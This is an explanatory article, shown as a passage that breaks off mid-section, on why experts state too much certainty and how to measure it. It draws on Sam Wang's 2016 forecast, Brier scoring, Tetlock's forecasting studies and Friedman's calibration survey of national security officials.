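# Why experts state extreme certainty, and how far to discount it

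## What it means for an expert to be too certain

An expert is too certain when their stated confidence is higher than the rate at which their claims prove true. Psychologists call this overprecision and treat it as one form of overconfidence. Most of the tools for measuring it come from meteorology, where forecasters make the same kind of prediction every day and soon learn whether they were right. The tools also work for economists, doctors, intelligence analysts, and anyone else who attaches a probability to a claim, as long as someone eventually finds out whether the claim was true.

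Sam Wang's forecast of the 2016 American presidential election is a clear case of an expert being too certain. Wang, a neuroscientist at Princeton University, ran the Princeton Election Consortium, a website that combined opinion polls into a probability of victory. Two days before the vote, *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* (Wang, 2016) explained why the site gave Hillary Clinton a 98–99% chance of winning. He had already tweeted "It is totally over", as a Caltech alumni article recalls, and promised to eat a bug if Donald Trump won more than 240 electoral votes. Trump won the presidency, and Wang kept his promise by eating crickets in honey (Alexandra King, CNN, *Poll Expert Eats Bug After Being Wrong About Trump*).

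Wang was too certain mostly because he underestimated how far the polls could all be wrong in the same direction. His code reduced the state polls to a single margin, the distance they would all have to move together to produce a tie, which stood at 2.6 points in Clinton's favour. To turn that margin into a probability, he had to guess the size of the shared error, and he assumed it was less than a point. The morning after the election, Wang (2016), in *Looking ahead*, admitted that he had misjudged it by a factor of five: "Polls failed, and I amplified that failure." Other modellers used much the same polls but were less certain. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, the *Huffington Post* gave Trump a 1.7% chance of winning, the *New York Times* 15%, and Nate Silver's site FiveThirtyEight 28.2%.

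### One forecast and a hundred

A single miss is limited evidence that an expert is too certain. A forecaster who says 90% expects one such claim in ten to fail, and any given miss may be that one. A miss at 99% is stronger evidence. If the things Wang called 99% certain really happened 85% of the time, a miss was fifteen times as likely as his number implied. But it is still one event, and people retell the story because the forecast failed. *Forecast verification*, a reference site maintained by meteorologists, gives the general rule that one probability forecast is hard to verify, so the checker needs a set of them.

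Of a hundred claims made with 90% certainty, about ninety should come true. The count will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of three, so 86 or 94 would not be surprising, but 70 would. This assumes the claims are independent, which they often are not. Wang's site covered 56 contests, counting the states, the District of Columbia and a few congressional districts, but polling errors in one state tend to occur in neighbouring states too. Fifty forecasts that fail for one shared reason are little more evidence of overconfidence than a single failure.

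Very high certainty also takes a longer record to check. A hundred claims made with 99% certainty should contain one failure on average. A forecaster whose claims come true only 97% of the time will still have one failure or none in about a fifth of such batches, and so will often look accurate.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, claims given a 90% probability come true nine times in ten. A calibration curve, which meteorologists call a reliability diagram, groups forecasts by stated probability and plots the share of each group that came true against that probability. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the curve follows the diagonal. *The Brier score and its decomposition*, a short tutorial by Stephan Kolassa, illustrates what to look for with 64 made-up forecasts.

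| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 25% | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 75% | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| 100% | 8 | 7 | 88% |

The forecaster in this table is fairly well calibrated in the middle of the scale but poorly calibrated at the ends. Events the forecaster ruled out happened one time in four, more often than events given a 25% chance, and one in eight events called certain did not happen. An overprecise forecaster is too certain at both ends of the scale, so their calibration curve is typically flatter than the diagonal, lying above it on the left and below it on the right.

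A useful forecaster needs discrimination as well as calibration. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but gives residents no help in deciding which days to carry an umbrella. Suppose a second forecaster says 95% before every wet day and 70% before every dry one. Those numbers are badly calibrated, yet anyone who has kept a record of them can tell which days will be wet. *Forecast verification* notes that a biased forecast may separate events from non-events well, and that calibration may then improve it. A listener can therefore correct for too much certainty, but cannot recover a distinction the forecaster never drew.

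### The Brier score

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted one number that would cover both qualities. He also had a practical complaint. Under the scoring schemes of his day a forecaster could do better by "playing the system" than by reporting what he thought the weather would do. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that gives no such opening. Take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, square the result, and average over all the forecasts:

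Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

Lower is better. In the modern version a perfect record scores 0 and a record of total certainty that is always wrong scores 1. (Brier's own scale ran to 2, because he counted the "rain" and "no rain" columns separately.)

Suppose ten events are in question and six of them happen. Three forecasters each give the same probability every time.

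| Always says | Penalty for each of the 6 that happen | Penalty for each of the 4 that do not | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.3625 |

In the last row, six penalties of 0.0025 come to 0.015 and four of 0.9025 come to 3.61, for a total of 3.625, or 0.3625 per event. The most certain of the three has the worst score, much worse than the one who admitted to knowing nothing.

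The formula for the score shows why. If events happen with frequency p and a forecaster always says q, the average score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term is the same for everyone, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The second is the penalty for miscalibration, which is 0 for the person who says 60%, 0.01 for the one who says 50% and 0.1225 for the one who says 95%. Moving q away from p can only worsen the score, and statisticians call a score with that property "proper". Brier thought that a forecaster who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would learn with a little experience that he was "fooling nobody but himself".

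The squaring matters because, as Kolassa points out, extreme forecasts would win if the score used plain distances. On the same ten events, the person who says 60% would score 0.48, the one who says 95% would score 0.41, and someone who said 100% every time would do best, at 0.40. People who judge pundits informally mostly look at who "called it", which also rewards extreme forecasts.

The formula also gives a rough test for very confident people. Someone who always says 95% must be right more than 72.5% of the time just to score better than someone who always says 50%. Someone who always claims complete certainty must be right more than 75% of the time.

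None of the three forecasters in the example discriminates at all, because each gives the same probability every time. A forecaster who gave 90% to the six events that happened and 10% to the other four would score 0.01. Kolassa's set of 64 scores 0.199, of which miscalibration adds only 0.012, while discrimination subtracts 0.061. A forecaster can therefore get a decent score despite some overprecision, so a checker who cares about certainty should also look at the calibration curve.

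Scores are comparable only across forecasters who faced the same questions, because it is easy to score well on rare events. A person who gives 1% to things that happen 1% of the time scores about 0.01 without any skill. A score for one event is also close to meaningless. On whether Clinton would win, Wang scored about 0.98 and FiveThirtyEight about 0.52, both far worse than a coin flip would have, though FiveThirtyEight's 72% for Clinton may have been sensible.

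### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

The word "overconfidence" can mean three things, which do not always occur together. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes them using the example of a student taking a ten-question quiz. A student who thinks she got five right when she got three has overestimated her performance. If she believes she came top when half the class beat her, she has overplaced herself. Overprecision is being surer than one's accuracy warrants. For example, a hundred students are overprecise as a group if each is at least 90% sure of having scored below five and twenty of them scored above it.

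To see how the three relate, Moore and Healy gave 82 students eighteen short trivia quizzes each and asked them to assign probabilities to their own possible scores and those of another participant. On hard quizzes, the students overestimated their scores by 0.79 of a point on average but underrated their performance relative to others. On easy quizzes, they slightly underestimated their scores and overrated their performance relative to others. They were overprecise at every level of difficulty. The ranges to which they attached 90.5% confidence contained the true score only 73.1% of the time. In *The End of Overconfidence*, a review of a later book by Moore, Joachim Krueger and Patrick Heck call overprecision the least intuitive of the three and report that its opposite rarely occurs.

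Overprecision is the fault that matters to someone listening to an expert. An economist may overrate her own talent or think herself better than her colleagues, but this matters to the listener only if it affects her claims. The listener needs to know how often she is right when she says she is 90% sure. Moore and Healy acknowledge that the categories overlap on a single yes-or-no claim. Someone who is too sure that absinthe is a liqueur and not a precious stone is both overestimating their performance on that question and being overprecise, and the remedy for the listener is the same either way.

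### Log odds

Percentages obscure differences between high levels of certainty. Going from 50% to 54% barely changes the chance of failure, but going from 95% to 99% cuts it from one in twenty to one in a hundred. Odds show this better, because 95% is 19 to 1 and 99% is 99 to 1. Log odds are the natural logarithm of those odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, even chances are at zero, and 99% and 1% are equally far from it.

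| Probability | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.94 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

On this scale, the move from 95% to 99% covers 1.65 units, more than the distance from 50% to 80%, so it should take more evidence to justify. Certainty, or 100%, is infinitely far away, so no finite amount of evidence can justify it. Corrections are also simpler to write in log odds, because adding to the log odds or shrinking them can never produce a probability above 100%.

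### What experts believe and what they say

Everything so far concerns stated certainty, the probability or sure-sounding wording that an expert gives in public, but the expert may privately believe something else. Wang's post of 6 November is an unusually clear example. In an update, he conceded that a larger polling error was "more reasonable" and would bring Clinton's chance down to 95%, but he declined to change the calculation so late because that "would not be kosher". The site went on displaying odds of about 99 to 1, though he thought 19 to 1 was the better figure. He didn't much mind because the site's purpose, he wrote, was to help readers decide where to put their political effort, and at either number the presidential race was "basically settled".

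Meteorologists call the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own best judgement "consistency", a term from Allan Murphy. It is the hardest quality of a forecast to check. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, assessed 590 temperature forecasts for Oklahoma City but could not assess their consistency, because they had no access to what the forecasters thought. An outsider who finds an expert's statements too certain therefore cannot tell from the record alone whether the expert's beliefs are too certain as well. Experts can also express less certainty than they have. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review of research on how people express uncertainty, notes that doctors may tell a patient a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is.

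The problem is worse when experts use words instead of numbers, as most do. Some institutions have defined "almost certain", but their definitions differ. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's rules for American intelligence analysts, defines it as 95–99%. The European Food Safety Authority defines it as 99–100%, Teigen reports. The American definition therefore allows up to one failure in twenty, compared with one in a hundred under the European definition.

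Outside such institutions there is no agreed scale, so readers supply their own. Teigen cites research in which people translated "not certain" into anything from 5% to 70%. Printing the official ranges does not reliably prevent such differences. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), which tested ways of presenting the American scale on 924 people, notes that readers often ignore numerical guidelines. Speakers still tend to prefer words, although listeners would rather have numbers.

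Expressing certainty in words instead of a number also protects the speaker. Nobody can compute a Brier score for "almost certain" or "it is totally over", and after a miss the speaker can always say that the words left room for it. We can measure how wrong Wang was because he published a number.

Where researchers have been able to put numbers on expert claims, stated certainty has usually exceeded accuracy. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made this comparison for political forecasters, and others have made it in several professions. The remaining questions are why experts' stated certainty is so high and what a listener who hears only the statement should do about it.

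## Tetlock's studies of expert forecasters

Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for about two decades, starting in the mid-1980s, and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005, reissued 2017). His 284 participants commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and included journalists, economists, foreign policy specialists and intelligence analysts. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) recall in *Forecasting Tournaments* that he had to promise anonymity to persuade wary professionals to take part.

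### How he posed and scored the questions

A typical question had three possible outcomes. Collins gives two examples in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*: whether a government would lose ground, keep its position or strengthen it at the next election, and whether GDP growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert rated each outcome from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10, so a 7 meant a 70% chance.

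Accounts of the study's size differ by a factor of three. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* gives some 28,000 predictions and Tetlock and Mellers give about 29,000, while others give 82,361. Experts gave three probabilities for each question they answered, which almost certainly explains the gap, since 82,361 divided by three is about 27,450. The larger figure would then count individual probabilities, and the smaller ones would count answered questions, just under a hundred per expert.

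Tetlock scored the experts' answers for calibration and discrimination and compared them with several other sets of forecasts. One was chance, which he nicknamed the dart-throwing chimpanzee and which gives each outcome of a three-way question a probability of one in three. Others came from simple formulas that projected the recent past forward, and from statistical models that predicted a quantity from its own history and that of related quantities. He also compared the experts with undergraduates and with "dilettantes", who were experts answering questions outside their own field.

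### Experts against chance, formulas and amateurs

*Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, lists the book's scores on an overall measure of accuracy, where higher is better.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Statistical models (autoregressive distributed lag) | 0.07 |
| Cautious extrapolation of each case's own trend | 0.035 |
| Aggressive extrapolation of each case's own trend | 0.025 |
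| Foxes | 0.015 |
| All experts | 0.00 |
| Average frequencies over the forecast period itself | 0.00 |
| Chance | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Frequencies from the recent past, narrow comparison | −0.025 |
| Frequencies from the recent past, broad comparison | −0.045 |

The formula that tied with the experts had an unfair advantage because it used frequencies that nobody could have known in advance. The trend formulas did not use this information and still beat the experts. Even the best human forecasters struggled to account for more than 20% of the variation in outcomes, while the statistical models accounted for an average of 47%.

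Knowing the subject helped up to a point. According to Steve LeCompte's review of the book, experts did better than undergraduates but about as well as dilettantes, and they overrated the chances of rare events more than dilettantes did. *Everybody's an Expert*, Louis Menand's *New Yorker* review, quotes Tetlock's summary that "we reach the point of diminishing marginal predictive returns for knowledge disconcertingly quickly." Tetlock thought that specialists who publish in top journals were no better than attentive readers of the *New York Times* at reading a new situation. He told Edge (2015) that the comparison came from a lunch in Berkeley in the late 1980s, when his companion offhandedly remarked that the average political expert would be hard-pressed to beat such a reader.

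In a 2017 interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock said that when experts were 90% confident that something would happen, it happened about 70% of the time. Under the Brier formula, a claim that comes true 70% of the time, stated at 90%, scores 0.7 × 0.3 + (0.9 − 0.7)², which is 0.25. Saying 50% every time earns the same score, so by overstating their certainty the experts lost all the credit that their knowledge would have earned.

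### Hedgehogs and foxes

Since the average expert did so poorly, Tetlock looked for traits that set the better ones apart. Education, years of experience, academic employment, access to classified information and being on the left or right were not statistically significant predictors of accuracy. The strongest correlate was how experts reasoned. Tetlock called the two styles of reasoning "hedgehog" and "fox", after an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs "know one big thing" and work everything out from it. Foxes "know many little things", borrow from several traditions and accept that the result will be untidy. A hedgehog's big idea could be free markets, socialism or environmental collapse, so hedgehogs do not share one ideology.

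In the table above, foxes did better than chance and hedgehogs did worse. The most accurate foxes' forecasts accounted for about 20% of the variation in outcomes, and the least accurate hedgehogs' forecasts for less than 7%. Overcoming Bias reports that foxes forecast better inside their own field than outside it, while hedgehogs forecast worse inside it. Hedgehogs were also notably weak on long-range questions. This may be because, according to LeCompte's summary of the book, hedgehogs think less flexibly the more they know and rely more on their big idea the further ahead they look. They also predicted dramatic change more often than foxes did, but most of the time things stayed roughly as they were.

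Extreme views made hedgehogs' forecasts much worse but hardly affected foxes'. Moderates generally forecast better than extremists, whether the scale ran from left to right or from optimism to pessimism. Foxes forecast better than hedgehogs, but even the best foxes did much worse than the statistical models.

Foxes could be too open to new possibilities. Tetlock had experts imagine a range of scenarios before forecasting, a common remedy for closed-mindedness. This made the foxes' scores worse, because they raised their probability for each vivid scenario until their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to far more than 100%. Hedgehogs dismissed the scenarios that did not suit them, and their scores did not change.

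### How experts explained their failures

Tetlock also checked whether experts changed their beliefs as much as they should have after seeing how their forecasts turned out. His standard was Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for how far evidence should change a belief. After a wrong forecast, foxes changed their beliefs by 59% of the amount the theorem required, and hedgehogs by 19%. After a correct forecast, hedgehogs changed theirs by 80% of the required amount, and foxes by 60%. Some hedgehogs became surer of their position after a wrong forecast.

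A made-up example shows how this lopsidedness builds up certainty. An expert is 80% sure of her theory, which gives some event a 20% chance, while a rival theory gives it 60%. The event happens. By Bayes' theorem, her confidence should fall to 57%. It falls only to about 67% if she updates like the average fox, and only to 76% if she updates like the average hedgehog. An identical question then comes up, and this time the event does not happen, as her theory predicted. Her confidence should now be 73%. The fox ends at about 75%. The hedgehog ends at 84%, which is higher than the 80% she started with, even though the two results together should have lowered her confidence.

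Experts who missed had reasons ready. LeCompte counts seven in the book:

1. The question was not a fair test of the theory.
2. An unlikely outside shock intervened.
3. The predicted outcome nearly happened.
4. It will still happen, only later.
5. Politics is hopelessly unpredictable anyway.
6. The error was the right one to make, given what was at stake.
7. It was bad luck.

The book's opening chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, gives examples of several of these from the spring of 2004, when supporters of the invasion of Iraq had to explain the missing weapons of mass destruction. Some told critics to be patient because the weapons would turn up, and others thought Saddam Hussein's party had moved them to Syria. A third group admitted overestimating the arsenal but said this had been prudent.

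Any of these excuses may be true in a particular case. The 2016 polls could have been off by less, and Sam Wang's forecast would then not be remembered as a failure. But the excuses look self-serving because experts applied them unevenly. Experts seldom accepted such excuses from rivals, and hedgehogs used them more than foxes did. Experts also remembered their own forecasts as more accurate than they had been and other people's as less accurate, so their memory of the record gave them little reason to be less confident.

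### What the popular retellings get wrong

On the overall measure, the average expert in Tetlock's study beat chance by 0.01, so the popular claim that experts are no better than a dart-throwing chimpanzee is close to right about the average expert. It is wrong about foxes, who did clearly better, and it ignores the undergraduates, whom the experts beat. Slate Star Codex reports that Tetlock takes pains to explain that the chimpanzee phrase was only a flashier way of saying "random". In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues explicitly deny that the 2005 book showed experts to be no better than chimpanzees. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), they write that individual forecasters beat chance "across the board".

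That seems to contradict the table, where hedgehogs fall below chance, but the two statements probably rest on different measures. "Across the board" appears in a discussion of discrimination alone, whereas the overall score also penalises miscalibration. Chance does well on calibration, because giving a third to each of three outcomes is perfectly calibrated when exactly one of them always happens. Hedgehogs could therefore tell likely events from unlikely ones better than chance and still get a lower overall score because they were too sure.

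The dilettantes in Tetlock's study were themselves sophisticated professionals, not a cross-section of the public, so the study does not show that experts predict no better than the general public. Menand drew roughly that lesson when he wrote that people who make prediction their business "are no better than the rest of us". Michael Gove, a leading campaigner for British withdrawal from the European Union, went further and cited the book as grounds for doubting the experts who warned against leaving. Tetlock told 80,000 Hours that this was "a somewhat dangerous misreading" and that ignoring experts completely was dangerous.

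In Tetlock's book, fame was the background trait that best predicted accuracy, but the correlation was mild and not statistically significant, and thinking style was a better predictor. His findings about fame are retold less accurately than his others. The host of Shrink Rap Radio introduced his work as showing that famous experts predict worse than dart-throwing monkeys, and people sometimes say that fame was the only thing that predicted accuracy.

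Tetlock's evidence on fame mostly concerns overconfidence. "Experts in demand," he writes, "were more overconfident than their colleagues who eked out existences far from the limelight." He also reports that balanced thinkers, who tend to argue "on the one hand" and "on the other", were less overconfident (r = .37) and less in the limelight (r = .28). These correlations are modest, with balanced thinking accounting for about 14% of the variation in overconfidence and 8% of the variation in prominence. Tetlock thinks that causation surely runs both ways, since overconfident experts may be more quotable and may also seek out attention. Listeners can reasonably be a little more suspicious of a famous expert's certainty, but fame alone does not show that the expert is wrong.

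### Objections and replies

The economist Bryan Caplan raised a strong objection in Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* (2005), soon after Tetlock's book came out. He admired the book but pointed out that Tetlock had deliberately picked hard questions. One test for including a question was that experts should not find it dumb. That test excludes the many questions on which a field firmly agrees, and experts are right about those nearly all the time.

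Hard questions explain some of the experts' poor accuracy but do not excuse their certainty, since an expert who faces a hard question can say 50%. Still, Caplan's point also matters for calibration. If Tetlock had included hundreds of easy questions, experts would have answered them correctly with at least 95% confidence, and the record of their surest claims would have looked much better. The figure of 70% for claims made with 90% confidence therefore describes experts on contested questions. Journalists usually ask experts about such questions, but the figure does not apply to an astronomer predicting an eclipse.

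Political analysts rarely state numerical probabilities, so some of the error Tetlock measured may come from his experts' inexperience with the scale. This may explain part of their overconfidence, but it cannot explain why foxes beat hedgehogs, because both groups used the same scale. Tetlock has since conceded that the study was not designed to get the best performance from participants. They had no prize to win and no public reputation at stake.

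Defenders of hedgehogs say that averages understate their value, because many of the most far-sighted predictions come from people so gripped by one idea that they will predict what everyone else thinks absurd. The economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs in a 2011 debate. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner replied, in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), that Tetlock's book or a later symposium on it had already dealt with each of his defences. In the book, Tetlock gave extra credit for bold predictions that came true, but no reasonable amount of credit closed the gap with foxes. Adjusting for the difficulty of the questions did not close it either. Giving credit for near misses helped hedgehogs, since they had more misses to excuse, but only implausibly generous allowances brought them level.

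Bold forecasts mislead because people remember the hits. Suppose two of ten unlikely events happen. A hedgehog who gave all ten a 90% chance called both, but has a Brier score of 0.65, where lower is better. A fox who gave all ten a 20% chance called neither, but scores 0.16. A listener who wants to know what might happen can still learn a lot from a hedgehog who takes a strange idea seriously. Tetlock says that political experts in general are very good at asking insightful questions and imagining possible futures. Listeners can use a hedgehog's ideas but should get the probabilities elsewhere.

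### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's next study, meant to find out how good forecasting could get, was part of a tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, five research teams and a control group gave probabilities on hundreds of questions, most of which closed between a month and a year later. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. IARPA chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, and ranked the teams by Brier score.

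The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. Its best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% on 86.2% of all daily forecasts, and it beat the simple average of the control group by 60%. The project assigned its volunteers at random to different working conditions, so Tetlock and colleagues could estimate how much each practice contributed. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters, training people to avoid common errors of judgement, and having them work in teams or prediction markets instead of alone each contributed about 10%. The training was simple and taught forecasters to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates when they had them.

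Better ways of combining the forecasts added a further 35%, the largest gain. The most successful method pushed the average forecast away from 50%, the opposite of discounting. When several people with different information each arrive at 70%, their combined evidence is usually stronger than any one of them realises. The project made the adjustment in log odds. Doubling the log odds of a 70% forecast, for example, raises them from 0.85 to 1.69, which is 84%. The right adjustment depends on how varied the forecasters' information is, and if they all rely on the same sources there is little reason to adjust the average.

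Each year the project put its top 2% of forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. In the second year, five teams of twelve superforecasters beat the accuracy targets that IARPA had set for the fourth, and their scores did not slip from one year to the next. Experts the project consulted had disagreed about whether creating these teams was wise. Some had expected the lucky winners to fall back towards the average, or the title to go to their heads, but neither happened in the first years.

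The evidence only partly supports the popular reputation of superforecasters. *Superforecasters A Decade of Stochastic Dominance* (2021) puts them over 30% ahead of intelligence analysts who had access to classified information, but it was published by Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the project and sells forecasts. A later review, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, attributes the project's result to its best method of combining forecasts, and its text was corrected after readers objected to the word "superforecasters". The tournament's questions were also geopolitical and closed within a year, so the results give little guidance on how well the same people would forecast AI.

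Moore, Swift and colleagues studied thousands of forecasters over three years in *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*. They found that confidence roughly matched accuracy, exceeding it by about 3 percentage points on average. Tetlock and his co-workers compare that result with weather forecasters, who are famous for their calibration. Most of the excess was at the top of the scale, where events given a 95% chance happened about 85% of the time, so they failed to happen about three times as often as forecast.

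The pundits in the earlier study were off by the same factor of three. Claims they gave 90% failed three times in ten instead of one. Training, feedback and public scoring therefore made forecasters much better calibrated overall, but did not eliminate overprecision in their surest claims. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different questions and the volunteers, unlike television pundits, could revise their answers as news came in.

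### Forecasts over 25 years

In a small part of the original study, Tetlock asked a few participants in 1988 and 1997 to forecast 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, so the last outcomes were not known until 2022. In both years he asked which countries would openly become nuclear powers, and in 1997 he also asked which borders would change, whether by secession, force or negotiation. He chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gives forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

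The groups were small, with 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Four of the 13 specialized in nuclear proliferation. Of the 34, eleven were proliferation specialists and nine had written about border disputes or secession. They spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues report these average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Question | Years ahead | Always giving the true base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
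|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear proliferation | 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear proliferation | 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Border change | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Border change | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Border change | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The proliferation specialists clearly beat the other participants, and their lead grew the further ahead they forecast. On average they gave a 25-year probability of 71% to Pakistan and 72% to North Korea, both of which went on to test weapons, while the others gave about 50%. The specialists also had a lower rate of false alarms, at 23% of their forecasts above 50%, against 45% for non-specialists. But they put Iran at 52%, and Iran had not declared a weapon by 2022.

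Specialists were no better than non-specialists at predicting border changes. Everyone underestimated how often borders would change, although forecasters usually predict too much upheaval.

Tetlock had found in 2005 that experts struggled to beat dilettantes, but these results showed experts beating them on one subject over a quarter of a century. The political scientist Daniel Treisman, one of three outside commentators, suggested that this was because expertise should help most where causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them. Building a bomb requires a known set of capabilities and motives, while borders move for all sorts of local reasons. If he is right, a listener should ask whether an expert's subject has that kind of regularity before deciding how much weight to give their certainty.

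The study is too small to be strong evidence by itself, as its designers say. They picked the questions to be answerable, and the scale moved in steps of ten points, so anyone who thought an event had a 2% chance had to write zero. Almost two-thirds of the judgements were zeros. In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* (2023), Paul Poast, another of the commentators, welcomed a systematic check in place of cherry-picked hits and misses. But he argued that a probability alone is of limited use to a government, which needs to know what would raise or lower it.

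Tetlock and his colleagues add a warning about rare disasters. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5%, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. No war came, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average Brier score on these questions of 0.85 against the others' 0.73. A good record on ordinary questions, even over 25 years, is therefore not enough to tell who is right about an event that has never happened.

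## How often sure experts are wrong in different professions

Tetlock's political experts were right about 70% of the time when they were 90% sure. National security officials did worse. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) describes the largest public test of their judgement, in which Friedman collected 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time.

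### National security officials

The officials were students at the US National War College, the NATO Defense College and two similar institutions in Canada and Norway. Officers normally need a degree from such a college to become a colonel. Between 2015 and 2023, nineteen groups took Friedman's online survey as part of their course. In most groups more than 90% took part, so the results do not just describe people who were keen to take a survey.

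Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most were claims that Friedman could check at once, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. A few were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. Friedman compared the officials with the Good Judgment Project's volunteers, who answered different questions, and with 775 online workers, who took the same survey as one of the War College classes.

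| Who made the judgement | True when they said 80% | True when they said 95% |
|---|---|---|
| National security officials | 55% | 62% |
| Good Judgment Project volunteers | 75% | 85% |
| Online workers | 55% | 55% |

Someone who says 95% instead of 80% is claiming to be wrong a quarter as often. But the officials were wrong 45% of the time when they said 80% and 38% of the time when they said 95%, so a listener learned little from which number they chose. Even when they said 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

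The average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of the officials scored worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by answering 50% every time. 16% scored worse than 0.335, the average for picking probabilities at random. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they did have knowledge, but their certainty cancelled out its benefit to their scores. Under the Brier formula, claims stated at 90% that come true 57% of the time score 0.354, which is worse than the average for random answers. Friedman calculates that 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain about every judgement.

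Friedman ranked the members of each class by how far their answers lay from 50% on average, and the surer officials tended to have worse Brier scores. A statement that an official rated 95% likely was still a little more likely to be true than one the same official rated 80% likely. But if two classmates disagreed, a listener who knew nothing else about them had no reason to favor the one who was surer on average.

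The officials erred more when they thought something was true than when they thought it was false. Statements they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time, a gap of 22 points. The gap was 33 points for statements they rated 90% likely. Friedman's wording of the questions could have caused this, so he ran an experiment. He asked some officials for the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chances that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two averages should add up to 100% at most. Across 280 such questions they added up to 110%, and they exceeded 100% on 244 of them.

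An expert asked "Will this happen?" is likely to give the event a slightly higher probability than one asked "Will this fail to happen?" A listener can guard against this by asking both questions. Friedman illustrates the danger with the American intelligence analysts who concluded in 2002 that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, when the tubes were for conventional rockets. He thinks analysts who weigh several explanations side by side are less likely to make this mistake.

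Tetlock's experts may have done badly partly because they were not used to giving numbers. Friedman tested this by having some officials answer with the American intelligence agencies' standard phrases instead of numbers, and they were still overconfident. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time, although the official definition allows for 5% at most. Statements they gave a "remote chance" were true 12% of the time.

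Friedman also tested a remedy by choosing 689 officials at random to read a short explanation before they started the survey. They read how overconfident earlier classes had been and that almost everyone would have scored better with less certainty. This took them two minutes on average. Their average Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the 643 who did not read the explanation, and nearly all of the gain came from giving less extreme answers. The officials who read it still did worse on average than someone who always said 50%. Each official took only one survey, so Friedman could not tell whether the effect lasts.

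The officials answered a classroom survey quickly, without staff or documents, and were told not to look anything up. Friedman says that his results measure intuition, which is only one input to real decisions. He also chose the questions, and most officials did not know the answers to most of them. An official who speaks about her own specialism after weeks of work may be much better calibrated. The officials were even more overconfident about the future than about facts, though the forecasting questions may have been harder.

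### Intelligence analysts who were not sure enough

The best evidence against a general discount comes from forecasts that analysts made as part of their jobs. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) checked 1,514 forecasts that fifteen analysts wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. Internal versions of their reports gave each forecast a probability out of ten, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Two experts from outside the division determined what had happened.

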